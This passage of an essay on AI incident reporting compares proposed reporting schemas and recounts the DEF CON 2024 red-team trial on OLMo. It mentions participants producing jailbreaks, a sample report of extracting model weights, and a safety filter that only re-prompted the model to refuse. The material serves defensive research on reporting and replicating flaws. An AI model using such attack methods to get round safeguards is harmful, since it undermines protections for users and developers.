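### Templates, checks and follow-up questions

Templates carry over almost unchanged, as long as the model version gets its own field with an "unknown" option.

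Automatic checks carry over with changes. Euler compared steps with a map of screens, while an AI form could compare the version entry with the developer's published list of snapshots. If someone enters only "Claude", the form could show the versions available on the date of the failure. It could also warn when a transcript seems to start mid-conversation.

Follow-up questions work only if someone can reach the reporter. Developer forms and bug-bounty platforms usually allow this. A database built from news reports typically has an article but no contact with the person who saw the failure. Its editors can write to the company instead, but Richards and colleagues found tagged company responses for only about 5% of incidents.

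Follow-up questions are also more urgent for AI failures. In the Home Assistant case, a maintainer took four weeks to ask for a missing configuration, and the delay did no lasting damage. If a company deletes its logs after 30 days, the same delay would leave two days to save them.

### Runs tried and failures seen

AI incident reports need a field for the number of runs tried and failures seen, because the same input can fail once and then work ten times. None of the app fixes closely matches this field. *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting* (2025), from Stanford CRFM, a research centre on large AI models, recommends that reports about a model's outputs include statistics on how often the undesirable output appears for relevant prompts.

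A count such as "three failures in ten runs" could refer to ten replays of the last turn, ten new conversations, or ten differently worded requests, which measure different things. The field should also record what the person repeated, on which version and date, and how they decided that a run had failed. It has to include the runs that didn't fail, or someone who tries 40 times and reports only the three failures will make a rare problem look constant.

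A form should accept a failure seen in a single run, because that is all most members of the public will report. Repeating the failure may be dangerous. After an agent deletes their database, few people would give it access again to test whether the failure recurs. The company is better placed to repeat the run, and after a serious incident it should do so enough times to detect an uncommon failure.

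### Four proposed schemas

Longpre and colleagues designed FLARE-AI for anyone who wants to report an AI flaw or incident. It opens with three yes-or-no questions: whether harm has already occurred, whether someone with bad intent could use the flaw, and whether the report involves child sexual abuse material. The answers determine which other fields appear, up to about 30. Six fields are required: a reporter identifier, the system, the type of flaw, a description, the kinds of impact and the time. The session identifier, the steps to reproduce and the statistics are optional.

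These choices make sense for a public form, since many users could not supply more. However, the six required fields help a company decide who should handle a report but do little to help anyone reproduce the failure. A better form could require the session identifier whenever the product displays one.

In FLARE-AI's sample report, the version entry is "GPT-3.5-Turbo", with no dated snapshot. The description explains how the reporter extracted part of the weights of two other OpenAI models, ada and babbage. The steps to reproduce outline the method and refer to separate code, but include no example queries. The sample illustrates the file format, so it is not evidence of what real reporters write. Still, checking the version entry against OpenAI's list of snapshots would have caught the missing snapshot.

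Security researchers tried early prototypes of FLARE-AI by reporting real flaws they had found, and their comments led to clearer terms and more "unknown" options. Nobody has measured whether FLARE-AI reports are easier to reproduce than others. In July, Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre (2026) described FLARE-AI as a demo that delivers reports to only a few organisations (*AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One*).

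Ezell and colleagues divide the information about an agent incident into what a report should contain and what companies should keep for investigators.

| | In the report | Kept for investigators |
|---|---|---|
| Activity logs | Redacted logs, or the relevant parts that are not sensitive | All inputs and outputs of the model and the software around it, with times and anonymised session identifiers |
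| System | Exact model and system version, temperature, random seed, links to public documentation | Documentation of training and testing, and a log of changes in each version |
| Tools | Name and version, what the tool lets the agent do, what access it requires | What the agent did with it, what it returned, any errors, and how the agent got access |

For severe incidents, they also want companies to let investigators run the same version of the model, either on site or through a special API. Their division is the most useful of the four proposals for replication because it covers evidence too sensitive to publish. But it is a framework for companies and depends on their cooperation unless a law requires it.

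*Practice-Informed, Practice-Ready* (Bieringer, McGregor and colleagues, 2026) proposes a schema for security incidents, in which somebody attacks an AI system. The schema has separate records for the vulnerability and the incident, because attackers can exploit one weakness many times. The vulnerability record has fields for the model version, a detailed specification (such as a link to the weights), the hardware and the entire system prompt, "if known". The version matters because an attack can work on version 1.3 of a model but not on 1.2 or 1.4, as in one of the schema's examples.

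The team began by asking 12 experts what they wanted in a reporting scheme. Only a quarter asked for the exact version, and only one asked for details such as the system prompt. Early feedback was that the schema was bureaucratic, and that reporters might not know the answers or want to share them outside the company. It is still undecided which fields should be compulsory. But in late 2025 ETSI, a European standards organisation, chose the schema as the basis for a standard, so its fields may become common.

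Three of the researchers separately filled in the schema for five incidents, and their agreement averaged 0.71 on a scale where 1 means identical answers. ChatGPT's agreement with human coders was only about 0.55, which is another reason not to let a language model fill in a report unsupervised.

Sidhu and colleagues published a template in 2026 that links initial, follow-up and final reports through a shared number. This suits AI incidents because a user can report the harm immediately and the company can add technical details later. The template also separates what the system did from what may have caused it. Reporters mark each date and number of people affected as known, estimated or unknown.

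However, the template requires the model version and has no "unknown" option for it, even though ordinary users are among the intended reporters. The coffee-machine customer would have to guess or give up. Sidhu and colleagues say that initial reports should allow for uncertainty, so the missing option is probably an oversight, and it would be easy to add.

| Item | FLARE-AI | Ezell and colleagues | Bieringer and colleagues | Sidhu and colleagues |
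|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model version | Part of the system's identification | In the report | Yes | Compulsory |
| System prompt | No separate field | In the retained logs | Yes, if known | No field |
| Sampling settings | No separate field | In the report | No separate field | No field |
| Exact inputs | Optional steps, files and session identifier | Redacted in the report, complete in the logs | No separate field | No field |
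| Runs and failures | Optional statistics | Not listed | No field | No field |

The gaps in the last column are smaller than they look because Sidhu and colleagues, in separate guidelines, tell companies to log inputs, outputs, version identifiers and configuration. But nothing in the template links a report to those logs. A field for the session identifier would link them.

### The DEF CON trial

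The largest field trial of structured flaw reports took place in August 2024 at DEF CON, a hacking conference in Las Vegas. *To Err is AI* (McGregor, Ettinger and colleagues, 2024) reports that 495 participants prepared 200 reports on OLMo, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI. The previous year's event had collected single examples of bad model behaviour. This time the organisers wanted proper evaluations, according to AI Village's *Announcing Generative Red Team 2 at DEF CON 32*.

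Most participants tested OLMo through a web interface that recorded every prompt and output. They selected their evidence and wrote an argument that the model's behaviour contradicted its documentation. A panel judged whether the flaw was important, whether the evidence supported it, and whether it did contradict the documentation. Reviewers fully reviewed only the reports that passed quick initial checks. The panel paid out $7,400 of a $10,000 prize fund.

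The automatic log worked well. Participants did not have to write down their steps, and they could not mislead the panel by submitting only the runs that failed. Spot checks found several reports whose arguments did not match the recorded data, and the panel might have missed these with only the reporters' summaries.

Most reports were returned at the first stage, most often because the participant had shown only one example of a known type of failure, with no evidence that the model failed systematically. The panel introduced a $50 payment for interesting single prompts and kept $500 for systematic failures. Participants then produced many jailbreaks, prompts that get around a model's safeguards, so the panel stopped paying $50 for those after the first day. One security engineer found these changes frustrating, but after several discussions with the panel he learned to show systematic failures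 and earned $2,350 in total.

Participants could not label outputs as safe or unsafe in the interface, so they had to describe their judgements in free text, and automatic scoring caused more confusion than it resolved. McGregor and colleagues consider adding such labels the most powerful improvement the organisers could make. A run-count field would also require these labels, since a failure rate means little if nobody knows which outputs counted as failures.

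The panel also found while processing reports that the system was more permissive than expected. WildGuard, a separate model that checked for harmful requests, should have guaranteed a refusal when it found one, but it only sent the request back to OLMo with added instructions to refuse. Participants did not know this, and many of their reports partly reflected it. Someone who ran the same prompts on OLMo with a stricter filter could have concluded that the reports were wrong. A complete log of what users typed and saw was not enough here, because only the people who ran the system could have supplied this setting.

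The trial shows that motivated people can write well-supported reports if the software records their work and someone helps them. It is weaker evidence about the general public, because the participants were hackers competing for money with a help desk in the room. They also all used the same known model, so the trial did not test whether reporters can identify a model's version.

Incident reports should not have to meet the panel's main standard, which is systematic evidence. That standard is reasonable when someone claims that a model has a flaw. But if a chatbot's advice has already injured a person, one occurrence is enough to report, and the company can find out how often it happens.

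### Objections to fuller reports

Long forms may discourage people from reporting. The security researchers whom Longpre and colleagues consulted said so, and FUSION's inexperienced users took about five times as long to write a report. This is a good argument against giving the public more compulsory fields, but a weaker one against longer reports in general, because software can fill in most of the additional fields. The deployer then has to do the work, and may be a small shop with no engineers, so the products that shops buy should save the environment record by default.

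Private conversations are a harder problem because a transcript may contain medical details, or emails from people who never agreed to share them. Removing names is not always enough. Sidhu and colleagues cite research in which attackers recovered sensitive information from anonymised data. They also accept that collecting less data makes incidents harder to trace.

Redaction can remove the cause of a failure too. In the coffee-machine case, someone might delete the customer's first message because it discusses a warranty claim, and lose the only mention of bleach. A safer method is to replace private details with invented ones of the same kind, rerun the conversation, and check that the failure still occurs. Only someone with access to the system can run this check, so the original should remain available to investigators under strict controls. The reporter should decide whether to share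 a transcript at all.

Companies often treat system prompts as trade secrets, or fear that attackers will study them for weaknesses. Leaks weaken the case for secrecy but do not remove it. A company could keep the prompt private and publish a fingerprint, a short code that a program computes from the text. If the company later releases the prompt, anyone can compute the code again and confirm that the text has not changed. To prevent people from testing guesses at a short prompt, the company should add random characters to the text before computing the code, and keep them with the prompt. The fingerprint does not prove that the model received that text, so an investigator would have to check the logs.

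Publishing exact inputs can also help attackers. McGregor and colleagues note that disclosure can guide bad actors to a flaw before anyone has fixed it. Security researchers normally delay publication until a fix is ready. For AI, a delay may not be enough, because an attack on one model often works on others whose developers haven't fixed the flaw. The exact attack text should therefore stay restricted for longer, but this need not prevent replication. In four of ROGUE-AI's failed attempts, the missing detail was that the product displayed images in its replies, which a report could include without giving away a working attack.

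Possessing some kinds of evidence is a crime. FLARE-AI does not accept reports about child sexual abuse material and directs people to the appropriate authorities instead.

Legal exposure affects both companies and researchers. Ezell and colleagues point out that companies are unsure what liability they take on when they document and share incident data. Researchers may worry that filing a report means admitting they broke a company's terms of use, which is why Longpre and colleagues changed the label "Policy violations" to "Potential policy violations". McGregor and colleagues recommend legal protection for independent testing. Confidential reporting helps companies up to a point, but it does not settle who is liable for the harm.

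If detailed logs increase a company's legal risk, it has a reason to delete them early. A schema can reduce this incentive by showing when evidence is missing. *AI Morbidity and Mortality* (2026), a framework for reviewing failures of AI in medical care, has a field for whether prompts, outputs and logs were available. Another field records whether being unable to reconstruct the event is itself a weakness in the institution.

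### A short public record and a fuller restricted one

Most of these objections are about who can read the information, so the practical answer is to keep two records of each incident. A short public record would let other developers, researchers and database editors learn from the failure. A fuller record, for investigators and the companies involved, would contain the system prompt, the complete inputs and the logs. FLARE-AI's design already does this in part by providing full technical details to developers and only public information to incident databases.

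Everything important could end up in the restricted record. Ezell and colleagues warn that the few people with access may lack the expertise to analyse an incident, and that their findings may never reach the public. The public record should therefore list what the restricted one contains, who holds it and until when. Readers could then tell whether a company is keeping a system prompt private or the prompt no longer exists.

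The public record should describe the task and its surroundings in the most detail, because differences between replications explained 75% of the variation in ROGUE-AI's harm rates, while differences between models explained 2%. It should still name the exact model version, because a failure may disappear in the next release.

The table lists recommended fields, filled in for the coffee-machine case. "Required" means a report is incomplete without an answer, but "unknown" always counts as an answer.

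| Field | Who fills it in | Required or optional | Public or restricted | Coffee-machine entry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Date and time of the failure | Reporter; software where possible | Required | Public | 3 November 2026, 19:12 |
| Product and access channel | Reporter | Required | Public | Support chat on the shop's British website |
| Observed behaviour and harm | Reporter | Required | Public, without names | Advice to add vinegar to a tank containing bleach; customer breathed in chlorine gas |
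| Session identifier | Software | Required if one exists | Restricted | Attached by the chat window |
| Transcript from the first message | Reporter, by export | Optional | Restricted; edited version public if the reporter agrees | Four customer messages and the replies |
| Model version | Deployer | Required | Public | Customer: unknown. Shop: snapshot of 14 August 2026 |
| System prompt | Deployer and developer, each for its own part | Required | Text restricted, fingerprint public | Shop's part: 212 words |
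| Sampling settings | Deployer | Required | Public | Temperature 0.7, everything else at its default |
| Tools, memory and agent framework | Deployer | Required | Summary public, details restricted | Manual search; no memory; release 3.1, which passes on only six messages |
| Exact inputs | Deployer, from logs | Required after serious harm | Restricted | System prompt, last six messages, one manual page |
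| Runs and failures | Anyone who repeats it | Optional for the reporter; required of the deployer after serious harm | Public | Customer: 1 of 1. Shop: 19 of 20 replays of the last turn |
| Missing evidence and the reason | Deployer | Required | Public | None |

The customer's original post on social media described only the observed behaviour and the harm. With this form, the customer could have taken a few minutes to add the time, the website and the whole conversation. Even if the shop then refused to help, a tester with permission to see the transcript could send the same four messages to the shop's assistant in the same order. By the fourth message, the software would again drop the mention of bleach, and the assistant would probably repeat the dangerous advice, even though neither the customer nor the tester knew about the six-message limit.

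The access channel matters just as much. If the tester pasted the whole conversation into the developer's own chatbot, the model would receive the word "bleach" and probably give a warning. The attempt on the shop's website would also fail to reproduce the problem if the shop had changed its software since November.

If the shop fills in its fields, outsiders could use the public record alone to build a similar assistant with the same snapshot and a six-message limit, then compare it with one that forwards every message. They would have to write their own system prompt, so their failure rate might differ from the shop's 19 in 20. An investigator with the restricted record could replay the exact inputs.

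The shop has little reason to do this work. A form can mark its fields as required, but the EU and Californian rules would not normally oblige a retailer to fill them in. The developer could require deployers, as a condition of using the model, to save an environment record with each reply and supply it when somebody reports harm.
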